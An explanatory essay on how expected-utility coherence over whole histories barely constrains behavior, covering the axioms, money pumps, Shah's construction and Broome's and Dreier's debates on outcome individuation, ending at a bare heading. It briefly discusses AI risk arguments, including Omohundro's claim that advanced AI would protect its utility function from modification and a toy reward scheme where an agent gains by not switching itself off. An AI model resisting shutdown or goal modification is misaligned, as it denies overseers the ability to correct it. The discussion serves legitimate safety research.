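# Why expected-utility coherence over whole histories barely constrains behavior

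## Coherence, and what a utility function can be about

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices should fit together, given what the agent wants and believes. Its standard account, expected utility theory, took its modern form in 1944, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the average value of some numerical score. This score is called a utility function, and preferences that meet the conditions are called coherent. Economists use the theory to model consumers and investors. Some AI safety researchers use it to reason about very capable machines, because they think training or competition would remove a machine's inconsistencies.

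How much behavior coherence rules out depends on what the utility function scores. Some patterns of behavior are incoherent if it scores only how the world ends up, but practically any behavior is coherent if it can score everything that happens along the way, including the agent's own actions.

### Outcomes, lotteries and the four axioms

The theory starts from a set of outcomes, the things an agent might end up with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses the example of three holidays, in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff, and a traveler who likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least. A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each, such as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. A guaranteed trip to Bangkok is also a lottery, in which Bangkok has probability 1. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are conditions on preferences between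 lotteries.

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. Offered Amsterdam or Bangkok, the traveler prefers one or is indifferent, but never lacks an answer.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles. If Cardiff beats Bangkok and Bangkok beats Amsterdam, Cardiff beats Amsterdam.
- Continuity: between a better and a worse outcome there is always a break-even gamble. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, is exactly as good as Bangkok for sure.
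- Independence: mixing the same third thing into two options does not change their order. If Cardiff beats Bangkok, then a coin flip between Cardiff and Amsterdam beats a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam.

Each axiom has critics. Many people feel that no risk of death is worth taking for $10. That preference would violate continuity, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Completeness looks doubtful if a preference is a considered judgment, since people often have no such judgment, but it holds automatically if a preference is whatever the agent picks when it has to pick.

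The theorem is that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that the agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when

Σ L(o)·u(o) ≥ Σ M(o)·u(o).

Here L(o) is the probability of outcome o under L, and each sum is over all outcomes. Each side is an expected utility, the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities.

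In the holiday example, set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and suppose the traveler is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Then u(Bangkok) = 3/4. If the traveler is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, independence lets them replace Bangkok with that gamble and value the flip the same. The flip then gives a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. Its expected utility is 0.375, so the traveler should prefer a 40 percent chance of Cardiff with Amsterdam otherwise. The same substitution reduces every lottery to some chance of the best outcome against the worst, and the agent prefers the lottery with the higher chance of the best.

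The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. Multiplying the old scores by 4 and adding 1 gives the three cities scores of 1, 4 and 5, which describe the same preferences. The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, which is also how Celsius and Fahrenheit differ. The traveler doesn't have to calculate anything, because the theorem is about how an observer can describe the preferences.

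Economists call a result of this kind a representation theorem. Andrews (2026) stresses in *Revealed Rationality* that the "if and only if" guarantees that behavior obeying the axioms has some objective behind it, but does not restrict what that objective is. A coherent agent's beliefs and goals could both be terrible.

The second freedom, which matters more for what follows, is the choice of outcomes. The theorem begins with "let there be a finite set of outcomes", and the axioms don't specify what belongs in that set. The theorem therefore applies equally well to narrow outcomes, such as holidays or bank balances, and to much broader ones. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) gives complete trajectories of an agent and its world as an example. The statistician Leonard Savage, who extended the theory in 1954 to agents with no given probabilities, wanted an outcome to cover everything that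 might happen to the person, as Thoma recounts in *Decision Theory*.

### The traveler who pays to go in circles

The best-known argument for obeying the axioms is that people who violate them can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers San Jose to San Francisco, Berkeley to San Jose, and San Francisco to Berkeley, and would pay $50 to act on each preference. Starting in San Francisco with $1,000, this person pays $50 to go to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco, ending up in the same city with $150 less. The remaining $850 pays for five more loops and the first two legs of another, leaving the traveler in Berkeley with no money.

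In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, credits a taxi version of the loop to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The $50 fares are from Richard Ngo's essay *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Philosophers call this kind of loop a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off for certain. A trading partner can repeat the cycle to keep taking the agent's money. The argument goes back at least to a 1955 paper by the philosopher Donald Davidson and colleagues.

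It helps to write out where the inconsistency lies. Let an outcome be a city together with the money left, and treat each ticket as a choice between stopping here and stopping there. The three purchases then require

u(San Jose, $950) > u(San Francisco, $1,000),
u(Berkeley, $900) > u(San Jose, $950),
u(San Francisco, $850) > u(Berkeley, $900).

Chained together, they give u(San Francisco, $850) > u(San Francisco, $1,000), which means the traveler would rather have less money in the same city. That preference is consistent by itself. To call the purchases incoherent, we have to assume both that outcomes are pairs of city and cash and that the traveler prefers more money to less.

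Under those assumptions the trip is what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, because staying home would have left the traveler in the same city with more money. The traveler can avoid this loss by ranking the cities consistently. Any consistent ranking works, including all six strict ones, so the money pump gives no reason to choose San Jose over Berkeley.

The outcome could instead be the whole journey. Suppose the traveler likes going round the bay, and gives utility 1 to the full loop and 0 to every other way the day could go. Each ticket is then a step toward the best available outcome, the $150 is the price of the loop, and no two choices conflict. Katja Grace of AI Impacts imagines an airline boasting that it has money-pumped its passenger, who isn't at all worried. The traveler buys the same tickets and spends the same money in both cases, and only the description of the outcomes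 has changed.

Experimenters avoid this problem by fixing the outcomes beforehand. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) asked language models questions based on the four axioms, and found that models that reason in text before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that answer at once. When one small reasoning model, Qwen3, had to choose between a sure sum and a gamble, its choice switched sharply at about the point where the gamble's expected payoff overtook the sure sum. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who found that money pumps can exploit language models with intransitive preferences. Models can fail tests like these only because the experimenter treats $5 in one question as the same outcome as $5 in the next, rather than giving each question its own outcomes.

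### Histories and policies

Describing an agent that acts over time takes more terms than describing one that chooses a holiday. Suppose a robot is in a room with a single lamp. At each step it observes whether the lamp is on or off, then presses the switch, waits, or twitches its arm to no effect. The lamp is off at first, the robot acts twice, and the episode ends after it observes the lamp once more.

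A history, or trajectory, is everything that happens from start to finish, step by step. One history here is "off, press, on, wait, on". Writers differ on what a history should record. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) lists alternating observations and actions, while Levine also includes states of the world that the agent never sees directly.

A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history so far. The robot can face four situations: the start of the episode, the lamp on after a press, the lamp off after a wait, and the lamp off after a twitch. "Press first; then wait if you pressed, press if you waited, twitch if you twitched" is a complete policy, even though a robot following it will press and then wait, and never reach the last two instructions. With three actions in each of four situations, there are 3 × 3 × 3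 × 3 = 81 policies without randomness, but they can produce only nine histories.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) uses the standard term "Markovian" for a policy whose next action depends only on the latest state. A robot with a deterministic Markovian policy cannot twitch first and then wait while the lamp stays off, because it must take the same action whenever the lamp is off. The robot has only nine deterministic Markovian policies.

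Suppose the switch fails at random one time in ten. A robot that presses and then waits has a 90 percent chance of the history "off, press, on, wait, on" and a 10 percent chance of "off, press, off, wait, off". Choosing a policy then means choosing a lottery over histories, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies once someone decides which features of those histories count as the outcome.

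### Four things to have preferences about

A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns values to. Four domains are common, and when the switch is reliable, the robot's nine histories show how they differ.

A utility function over final states depends only on how the world ends up. The robot's world can end in two ways, lamp on or lamp off, so such a function consists of just two numbers. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) similarly represents an agent's final goals with a utility function over final outcomes.

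Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does, usually with rewards summed over states. Each state has a fixed reward, and the utility of an episode is the total. If the reward is 1 for a lit lamp and 0 for a dark one, the nine histories have three distinct totals, 0, 1 and 2.

An observation history records what the agent observed at each step, in order. The robot can observe four sequences: off–off–off, off–off–on, off–on–off and off–on–on. An action-observation history also records what the agent did, and all nine episodes have different action-observation histories.

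Three pairs of episodes show what each domain can tell apart.

| Pair of episodes | Final states | Rewards summed over states | Observation histories | Action-observation histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press, wait (off–on–on) and wait, press (off–off–on) | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| Press, press (off–on–off) and wait, press (off–off–on) | Different | Same | Different | Different |
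| Wait, wait and twitch, twitch (both off–off–off) | Same | Same | Same | Different |

Final states and summed rewards each distinguish some episodes that the other does not. Discounting, which makes later rewards count for less, would distinguish the second pair, because the lamp is lit earlier in one episode than in the other. No reward that depends only on states, discounted or not, can distinguish waiting from twitching. A reward that also depends on the action can, and many reinforcement-learning setups allow such rewards.

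Summing rewards over states limits which preferences a designer can express, even with a discount. Suppose the designer wants the lamp to change at the last step, whether it was on or off before. Then off–on–off must score higher than off–on–on, and since the two differ only at the end, off must have a higher reward than on. But off–off–on must also score higher than off–off–off, so on must have a higher reward than off. No reward on states can satisfy both requirements. A utility function over observation histories can, by assigning 1 to the two sequences the designer wants and 0 to the others.

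The designer's wish breaks none of the four axioms, but it does break an extra condition that Bowling and colleagues add to them. They prove this condition necessary and sufficient for turning a utility function over histories into a sum of rewards that each depend only on the latest observation and action. Roughly, the condition allows a shared first step to shrink the difference in value between two possible futures by a factor tied to that step, but not to change the difference in any other way. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, also need conditions beyond the original four to recover summed rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that without such additions, the axioms applied to lotteries over trajectories yield only a function from trajectories to numbers. Discounted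 reward is then one special case among many, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats it that way.

Observations can also fail to match the state of the world. If the robot's camera jams on a picture of a lit lamp, a utility function over observation histories may score the episode as a success even though the room is dark. In the lamp example, the robot sees everything that matters, so this difference doesn't appear.

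Defining utility only over final states is the most restrictive option, and it excludes some ordinary goals. Ngo's essay gives the example of an author who wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in the last year might not contain enough evidence to show whether the author succeeded, because records can be lost or forged. The goal makes sense, but it is about a history. Ngo also points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent's utility function to range over states of the world instead of whole trajectories. Defining coherence as maximizing some utility function therefore leaves the function's domain unspecified.

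## Why every policy maximizes some utility function over histories

Anyone who knows an agent's whole policy can write down a utility function over histories that the policy maximizes. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against a popular argument that superintelligent machines would be dangerous.

That argument starts from money pumps and similar traps. An incoherent agent follows a dominated strategy, like the traveler who paid to end up back in the same city. We shouldn't expect to catch a much smarter agent in such a mistake, because it could also notice the mistake and correct it. It might ignore a mistake that loses it very little, but then outsiders won't find anything to exploit. So a superintelligent system should look to us like an expected utility maximizer. Many researchers think such maximizers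 are dangerous, so they expect any superintelligent system to be dangerous, whatever its design.

Shah accepts that the system will look like a maximizer, but he objects that every system does, including harmless ones, so the description is no reason for alarm. He separates two ways of arguing that AI systems will have goals: inferring goals from intelligence alone, and predicting that people are particularly likely to build such systems. In the essay, he disputes only the first, and he thinks people probably will build systems with goals.

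### The construction and its proof

Let π be a deterministic policy, meaning one that never randomizes. Give each complete action-observation history H a score as follows:

U(H) = 1 if every action in H is the one π prescribes at that point,
U(H) = 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows π takes the prescribed action at every step, whatever it observes. Every history it can produce therefore contains only prescribed actions and has utility 1, so the agent's expected utility is 1.

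An agent following any other policy departs from π at least once with some probability p. Its history scores 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise, so the policy's expected utility is 1 − p. Since p is never negative, no policy has higher expected utility than π.

The proof assumes nothing about the environment. The lamp switch from the earlier example could fail at random, or a hostile person could choose what the robot sees, and π would still score 1. The agent's beliefs don't matter either. The agent may be unsure which of several environments it is in, but π scores 1 in each of them, so its expected score is 1 whatever probabilities the agent assigns to them.

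Suppose the switch fails one time in ten, and π is "press, then press again if the lamp is still dark and wait if it is lit". A robot that presses and then always waits departs from π only when the switch has failed, so it scores 0.9.

The construction makes π strictly better than any policy that has some chance of acting differently. A function that gives every history the same score would also make π a maximizer, but it would do the same for every other policy. The only policies that tie with π are those whose differences from it never show up in behavior. Bowling and colleagues discuss such a case, in which two policies prescribe different actions in a state that neither ever reaches. Both lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so an agent that cares only about outcomes must be indifferent between them.

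The histories have to record the agent's actions. Otherwise, waiting and twitching in the dark room would produce the same history, and no utility function could make twitching the uniquely best policy.

### How many policies this covers

A simple machine has two possible actions and two possible observations, and it runs for ten steps. In each step it acts and then observes, which can go four ways, so there are 4^10 = 1,048,576 possible complete histories.

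The machine's decisions are easier to count. If it is deterministic, its policy and its observations so far already determine its past actions, so it can reach only one situation for each sequence of observations. That makes one situation at the first step, two at the second, four at the third and 512 at the tenth, for a total of 1,023 decision points. With two choices at each, there are 2^1023 deterministic policies, or about 9 × 10^307. (A complete policy also has instructions for 348,502 situations that the machine could reach only by disobeying it. They never affect what happens, so this count leaves them out.)

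Each of these policies is the best one for its own utility function, which assigns 1 to the 1,024 histories the policy can produce, one for each sequence of ten observations, and 0 to the million or so others. If the observations are fair coin flips, the next-best policies differ from it at a single decision point in the last step. The machine reaches that point in one run out of 512 on average, so their expected utility is 511/512, compared with 1 for the best policy.

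If we learn that the machine maximizes expected utility over action-observation histories, and nothing else, we can't eliminate even one of the 2^1023 candidates.

### A correction about episodes that end early

In Shah's slightly different version of the construction, the agent gets 1 at every step where it takes the prescribed action, and its utility is the total. He noted that others had given the construction before and pointed to a passage in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018), a research plan for training AI systems on a learned model of what their users want.

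Leike and colleagues used it for a more hopeful purpose, to argue that a suitable reward function exists. Let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as its user intends, and reward the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They argue that if H isn't empty, an agent that maximizes this reward will stay within H. The agent also needs some way to stay within H whatever the environment does. Shah's case meets this requirement automatically, because membership there depends only on the agent's own actions. They add that a reward function can exist without being useful in practice, because the learned model may be too small to represent it, need too much data, or generalize badly.

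David Krueger, who co-wrote the paper, pointed out in a comment on Shah's essay that rewarding an agent for each step on which it follows a policy π can make disobeying π the better choice. Suppose an episode lasts at most ten steps, and π is "switch yourself off at step one; if you are still running, press the lamp switch at every later step". An agent that obeys π gets a reward of 1, because the episode ends when it switches off. An agent that waits at step one disobeys π once, but can then obey it for nine steps and get 9.

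Krueger's remedy follows the paper's wording and gives the agent no reward from the moment it departs from π. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that episodes never end early. If every episode has exactly ten steps, following π throughout gives a total reward of 10 and each departure lowers the total by 1, so rewarding each step separately works.

Another repair, used in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022), is to give 0 for a prescribed action and −1 for any other, so an agent can't gain by prolonging the episode. Alternatively, each step can be worth a third of the one before. Obeying now is then worth twice as much as obeying at all later steps combined, so a single departure never raises total utility. The table compares the four schemes in the switch-off example.

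| Scheme | Switch off at step one | Disobey once, then obey for nine steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each prescribed action | 1 | 9 |
| 1 for the whole history if every action is prescribed, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 for each prescribed action, −1 for each departure | 0 | −1 |
| 1/3 for obeying at step one, 1/9 at step two, and so on | 0.333 | 0.167 |

Skalse and colleagues' version also shows that the construction doesn't depend on complicated functions of long histories. Their policies depend only on the current state, and their rewards only on the current state and action, but every policy is still optimal for some reward function. They mention the result because other researchers had argued that agents which maximize reward tend to seek power. The construction shows that some reward functions make the opposite behavior optimal, but it doesn't show how common such functions are.

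### Twitching robots

A system is goal-directed, in the ordinary sense, if it acts to bring about some result across many circumstances. Shah relies on an intuitive sense of the term and gives examples that clearly fall outside it: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always chooses "A", and an agent that follows a table of actions filled in at random. Each maximizes expected utility for some utility function, and none can be exploited as judged by that function, since each already has the highest possible score. But it would be odd to say that any of them has a goal. Shah concludes that we can't infer that a system has goals just because we can describe it as maximizing expected utility.

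One reader objected that a twitching robot might be dangerous, because it might gather resources to protect itself from breaking down and losing the ability to twitch. That would be true of a robot designed to twitch as much as possible, and Shah agrees that a superintelligent one would be a threat. His example is a much simpler machine, such as a motor wired to a random number generator. It doesn't calculate utilities, and if it breaks, it stays broken. The utility function that fits its behavior assigns a utility of 1 to a history in which it breaks at exactly that moment.

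Someone might also object that these systems aren't intelligent, and that the worry was only about intelligent ones. Shah answers that a system could model the world well enough to work out how to achieve almost anything and still twitch, because its model isn't connected to its motor. He admits that nobody would want to build such a system. But then the case for expecting goals depends on what people build rather than on a theorem. If someone instead defines intelligence to include having goals, Shah would ask whether we need to build systems that are intelligent in that sense, or whether something else might be equally useful.

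Krueger had a different reservation. Most policies over long histories have no pattern, so an agent could follow one only by looking up each action in a table. The table needs 1,023 entries for the ten-step machine, but a machine that runs for 300 steps would need about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The policies of real machines therefore come from a tiny, unusually orderly subset, and Krueger suspects that goals are much more common there. This is a good objection to treating all policies as equally likely, but it doesn't apply to the twitching robot, because a program that repeats one action forever is about as short as a program can be.

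Shah's argument is about systems whose behavior can merely be described as maximizing a utility function. He makes an exception for systems that contain an explicit utility function and calculate how to maximize it. He expects most of those to have goals, because a function has to be fairly simple for anyone to write it down, and simple functions seem especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior.

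The difference matters for some well-known arguments about AI risk. Omohundro, who gave the taxi example, argued that advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification. But he defined an AI as a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them, so he assumed the goals rather than deriving them from coherence.

Another common warning, that maximizing even a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic, applies only to some functions. Suppose a function gives 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The worst result of maximizing it is a stubbed toe. Shah finds the warning plausible for functions that get some important concept wrong, such as whether people care that their experiences are real. Functions built around such concepts are a small and special group.

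*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, a reply to Shah, accepts his reasoning as technically sound but adds that the robot's utility function is useless for prediction, because we have to know what the robot will do before we can write the function down. It compares explaining behavior this way to blaming a mysterious event on a witch down the street, which would also fit whatever happened. The reply then argues that a system has goals when treating it as a maximizer is the best way to predict it, a much stricter condition that Shah's robot doesn't meet.

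### What the theorem is good for

Shah later suggested that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is best understood as a way to describe choices compactly, although it might seem to have no content if every policy maximizes some utility function over histories.

Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. Without any axioms, describing an agent's choices between them means listing its choice for each of the 45 pairs. If its preferences are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. There are infinitely many lotteries, or ways to spread probability over the ten outcomes, so nobody could list a choice for every pair of lotteries. The theorem reduces this infinite list to ten numbers, the utilities of the outcomes.

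Shah also asks us to imagine a universe without chance, where an AI can foresee exactly what each action leads to. Most of the axioms are about gambles, so almost the only requirement left in that universe is transitivity, which rules out circular preferences. If advanced AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous there too, but it would be very strange if the danger followed from transitivity alone. In Shah's view, the risk depends on how an AI ranks particular outcomes, which the axioms don't specify.

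When outcomes are whole histories, a list of utilities is no longer a shorter way to describe behavior. For the ten-step machine, that list has 1,048,576 entries, while 1,023 yes-or-no entries are enough to specify everything the machine will do. We could shorten the list to "1 if the machine follows its policy, otherwise 0", but that description would have to include the policy.

### Policies that flip coins

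The construction assumed a deterministic policy, and policies that randomize don't fit as neatly. Suppose the lamp robot presses with probability q and otherwise waits. Let P be the expected utility if it presses, and W if it waits. Then its expected utility overall is

qP + (1 − q)W.

This is a weighted average of P and W, so it can't exceed the larger of them. It equals the larger one only if the robot always takes the better action or if P and W are the same. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) states the general result that expected utility is linear in a policy's probabilities, so some deterministic policy is always optimal. A policy that randomizes can be optimal only when the actions it mixes have equal expected utility.

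We can create the tie by changing the rule so that an action counts as prescribed whenever the policy gives it a nonzero probability. A robot that flips a coin between pressing and waiting then gets the full score of 1, and so do robots that press always or 99 percent of the time. Skalse and colleagues get the same result with their rewards, which make a deterministic policy the only optimal one but let a randomizing policy tie with others.

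*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability. No reward that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state can make this the only optimal policy. If it is optimal, the three throws must have equal expected reward, so always throwing rock is optimal too. Letting utility depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the random policy's expected utility is still an average over the throws.

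The result is different for the same paper's other example, in which the task is to keep moving in one direction, no matter which. If always going left and always going right are both optimal for a reward of this kind, then so is wandering back and forth. A utility function over histories can rule out the wandering by giving 1 to the all-left and all-right histories and 0 to everything else. It still can't require the agent to pick its direction by a fair coin flip.

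Whether a machine randomizes in this sense depends partly on what we include in the history. Suppose the robot looks at a coin, then presses if it shows heads and waits if it shows tails. If the history records the coin as an observation, the robot is following a deterministic rule, and the original construction makes that rule uniquely best. If the coin is hidden inside the robot and the history leaves it out, the robot's policy is random and can at most tie for best with other policies.

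### What the axioms still forbid

A policy specifies only what an agent does in situations it might face. The expected-utility axioms also apply to preferences between lotteries the agent will never be offered, and those preferences can be incoherent even when the outcomes are whole histories.

Take three histories of the lamp robot, with every observation and action fixed:

- Bright: off, press, on, wait, on.
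- Late: off, wait, off, press, on.
- Dark: off, wait, off, wait, off.

Suppose an agent must choose between Late for certain and a lottery with an 80 percent chance of Bright and a 20 percent chance of Dark. The agent likes certainty, so it picks Late. Then it must choose between a 25 percent chance of Late and a 20 percent chance of Bright, where either lottery otherwise gives Dark. Now neither option is certain and the chances are nearly equal, so it picks the lottery with Bright. The French economist Maurice Allais made choices like these famous in the 1950s, and many people find them natural.

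Write b, l and d for the utilities of Bright, Late and Dark. The agent's two answers require

l > 0.8b + 0.2d,
0.25l + 0.75d < 0.2b + 0.8d.

Subtracting 0.75d from both sides of the lower inequality and multiplying by 4 gives l < 0.8b + 0.2d, which contradicts the upper one. The agent has violated independence, because the later pair of options is the original pair with a 75 percent chance of Dark mixed into each. No utility function over these histories, however complicated, fits both answers. The same is true of an agent that prefers Bright to Late, Late to Dark, and Dark to Bright.

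It is much harder to catch an agent doing this in real life, because we have to offer it one choice after the other. By the time it faces the second choice, every history still open to it includes the first question and the answer it gave. If the lamp now stays dark, the full history is "took the sure thing, then gambled, then darkness", which was not a possible result of the gamble the agent turned down earlier. The two inequalities no longer involve the same three numbers, so they can't contradict each other. We can also use the construction again, giving 1 to every history in which the agent takes the sure thing and later the gamble, and 0 to all others. Both of its choices then maximize expected utility.

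The same thing happens with any two choices in one life. The later choice always has a different past, so an agent never faces exactly the same lottery over complete histories twice. Erasing its memory between the choices wouldn't change this, because the earlier choice would still have happened. An observer sees only one history, and AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* notes that the agent could have a utility function that rates this history above all others.

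Restarting an AI program from a saved state is a fairer test, because the program can then answer each question with the same past. But the two runs still contain different questions, so their histories differ. To call the program inconsistent, we first have to decide that darkness after one question is the same outcome as darkness after the other.

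## When two outcomes count as different in the philosophy of choice

Since at least the early 1990s, philosophers have argued about when two outcomes count as the same. The question matters especially to followers of David Hume, who wrote that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes two versions of this view. Extreme Humeans think no preferences are irrational, while moderate Humeans think some combinations of preferences are irrational even though no single preference is. One such combination is preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Another is preferring the worse of two means to an end when you don't care about the means themselves.

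Expected utility theory suits moderate Humeans well, because its axioms constrain only how preferences fit together. But if the axioms permit every combination of preferences, the moderate view is no different from the extreme one. Broome argued that they do permit every combination unless something limits how we describe outcomes.

### Maurice's holiday

Broome's example is a man called Maurice. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But if the choice is between home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home. (Choosing Rome over the mountains doesn't strike him as cowardly, only as cultured.) If X ≻ Y means that Maurice prefers X to Y, then

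home ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home.

This violates transitivity, so no utility function over the three holidays fits it.

Yet Maurice doesn't seem confused. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, points out that cases like this are easy to produce with a person who cares about two or more things, one of which matters only in some comparisons. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, retells another example from the economist Amartya Sen. A guest chooses between two desserts, and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. But when choosing between the two apples, the guest politely takes the small one.

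The usual remedy is redescription, which philosophers also call fine individuation or reindividuation. We split one outcome into several finer ones, so that a seemingly inconsistent pattern of choice becomes consistent. For Maurice, staying at home after refusing to go mountaineering is cowardly, and staying at home after turning down Rome is not. If we treat these as different outcomes, his choices become

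home (not cowardly) ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home (cowardly).

The new ranking has no loop, and utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0 fit it. The guest's choices also become consistent if taking the big apple and leaving the host a small one counts as a separate, rude outcome.

### Herb's shares

Filipović's other character, Herb, is choosing shares, and his only objective is a higher return. He likes the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He hates the idea of Volkswagen when the alternative is Renault, and he hates the idea of Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. His preferences are therefore

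Fiat ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat.

Hardly anyone would call this rational. But we can write Fiat(R) for "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and Fiat(V) for "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen", and then Herb's preferences are as orderly as Maurice's:

Fiat(R) ≻ Renault ≻ Volkswagen ≻ Fiat(V).

The same trick works on any cycle, and even on a tangle of overlapping cycles if we split every option according to its alternative. Maurice's three holidays then become six outcomes, and his choices are

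home(R) ≻ Rome(H),
Rome(M) ≻ mountaineering(R),
mountaineering(H) ≻ home(M).

Transitivity only applies when two preferences have an outcome in common, and here no outcome appears twice. If we give every outcome on the left a utility of 1 and every outcome on the right a utility of 0, each choice maximizes utility. The construction over histories in the previous section did the same thing on a larger scale.

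Broome asked, "Where will it all end?" To keep transitivity from becoming empty, we need a rule that lets Maurice treat "home" as more than one outcome but doesn't let Herb do the same with "Fiat".

### Differences that justify a preference

Broome proposed two rules for handling differences between outcomes and regarded them as much the same. Under the first, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under the second, any difference can make two outcomes distinct, but the agent must be indifferent between them unless they differ in a way that makes a preference rational.

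Suppose Herb has no good reason to value Fiat differently depending on the alternative. If we then count Fiat(R) and Fiat(V) as the same outcome, his original cycle returns. If we count them as different outcomes but require him to be indifferent between them, he can't also satisfy transitivity. His ranking runs from Fiat(R) at the top to Fiat(V) at the bottom, so transitivity requires him to prefer Fiat(R).

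For Broome, a difference justifies a preference if it changes how good the outcome is. If staying at home after turning down the mountains really is cowardly, that outcome is worse, and Maurice can treat it as different. If it isn't cowardly, he is in the same position as Herb.

Most people would probably accept these verdicts, but reaching them requires us to judge what is worth caring about. A Humean can't do that, because it means calling some individual preferences irrational. Broome concluded that moderate Humeans must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

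Humeans can criticize Herb in another way. If he cares only about returns, and his feelings are no guide to returns, then he is choosing bad means to his own end. But if he also hates certain pairings for their own sake, this criticism fails, because he has feelings about the means themselves.

Broome's rule is also hard to apply. Filipović, following a point by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, changes Maurice's reason for going mountaineering. Maurice knows that at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing that after turning down real ones. If feeling silly justifies splitting "home", it is hard to see why Herb's hatred doesn't justify splitting "Fiat", since both are unpleasant feelings caused by a particular alternative. If it doesn't, Maurice has to ignore something that bothers him, and it isn't clear why he should want to be rational in that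 sense. Asking whether the silliness really makes his evening worse doesn't settle the matter, because to answer we would already need to know whether it is reasonable for him to mind.

### Preferences that no choice could reveal

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) hoped to read decision theory as a Humean account of practical rationality. He limits redescription by asking Maurice about more of his preferences, which doesn't require anyone to judge Maurice's values.

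Maurice's new ranking has four outcomes, which make six pairs, but only three of those pairs are choices he could face. For example, nobody can offer him a choice between mountaineering and "home when the alternative is Rome", because the alternative to home would then be mountaineering. Dreier calls preferences about such pairs non-practical. They are like preferences between gambles that nobody will ever offer.

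Maurice can still imagine being at home with nothing cowardly about it, and ask himself whether he would prefer that to mountaineering. If so, his ranking is transitive. If he would still rather be in the mountains, he has a cycle that splitting "home" doesn't remove. An agent can therefore fail Dreier's test, so transitivity isn't empty. Relying on imaginary choices also has a precedent. Filipović notes that Savage's theory uses "constant acts", which lead to the same outcome whatever happens in the world, although people can rarely choose them.

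But Herb can pass the test too. He likes Fiat when it is next to Renault, so it would be natural for him to prefer Fiat(R) to both Volkswagen and Fiat(V). Filipović objects that anyone with cyclic preferences could also have suitable non-practical preferences, and that these don't make their actual choices any less circular. So the test excludes some people, but not people like Herb, whom we wanted to exclude.

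Mamou argues that Dreier's test also excludes some of the wrong people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But if she goes to Rome when she could have stayed at home, she gets homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. To pass the test, she would have to prefer "home when the alternative is Rome" to mountaineering. She would rather ski, so she fails, though her reasons are as good as Maurice's. Her friend Alanis is exactly like her, except that Alanis enjoys the relief of not being homesick in Rome more than she enjoys skiing. Alanis passes, but her preference has nothing to do with the cowardice that was supposed to justify splitting "home" into two outcomes.

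The natural repair is to split "Rome" for Mauricette instead:

Rome(M) ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome(H).

Mamou accepts that Dreier could extend the test to all such comparisons, but thinks it would then demand too much. With ten options, counting each option as a different outcome for each alternative it is paired with gives 90 outcomes and 4,005 pairs of outcomes. Only 45 of these pairs could be real choices, so a person would have to consider 3,960 imaginary ones before anyone could call them rational.

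### Letting the agent say what matters

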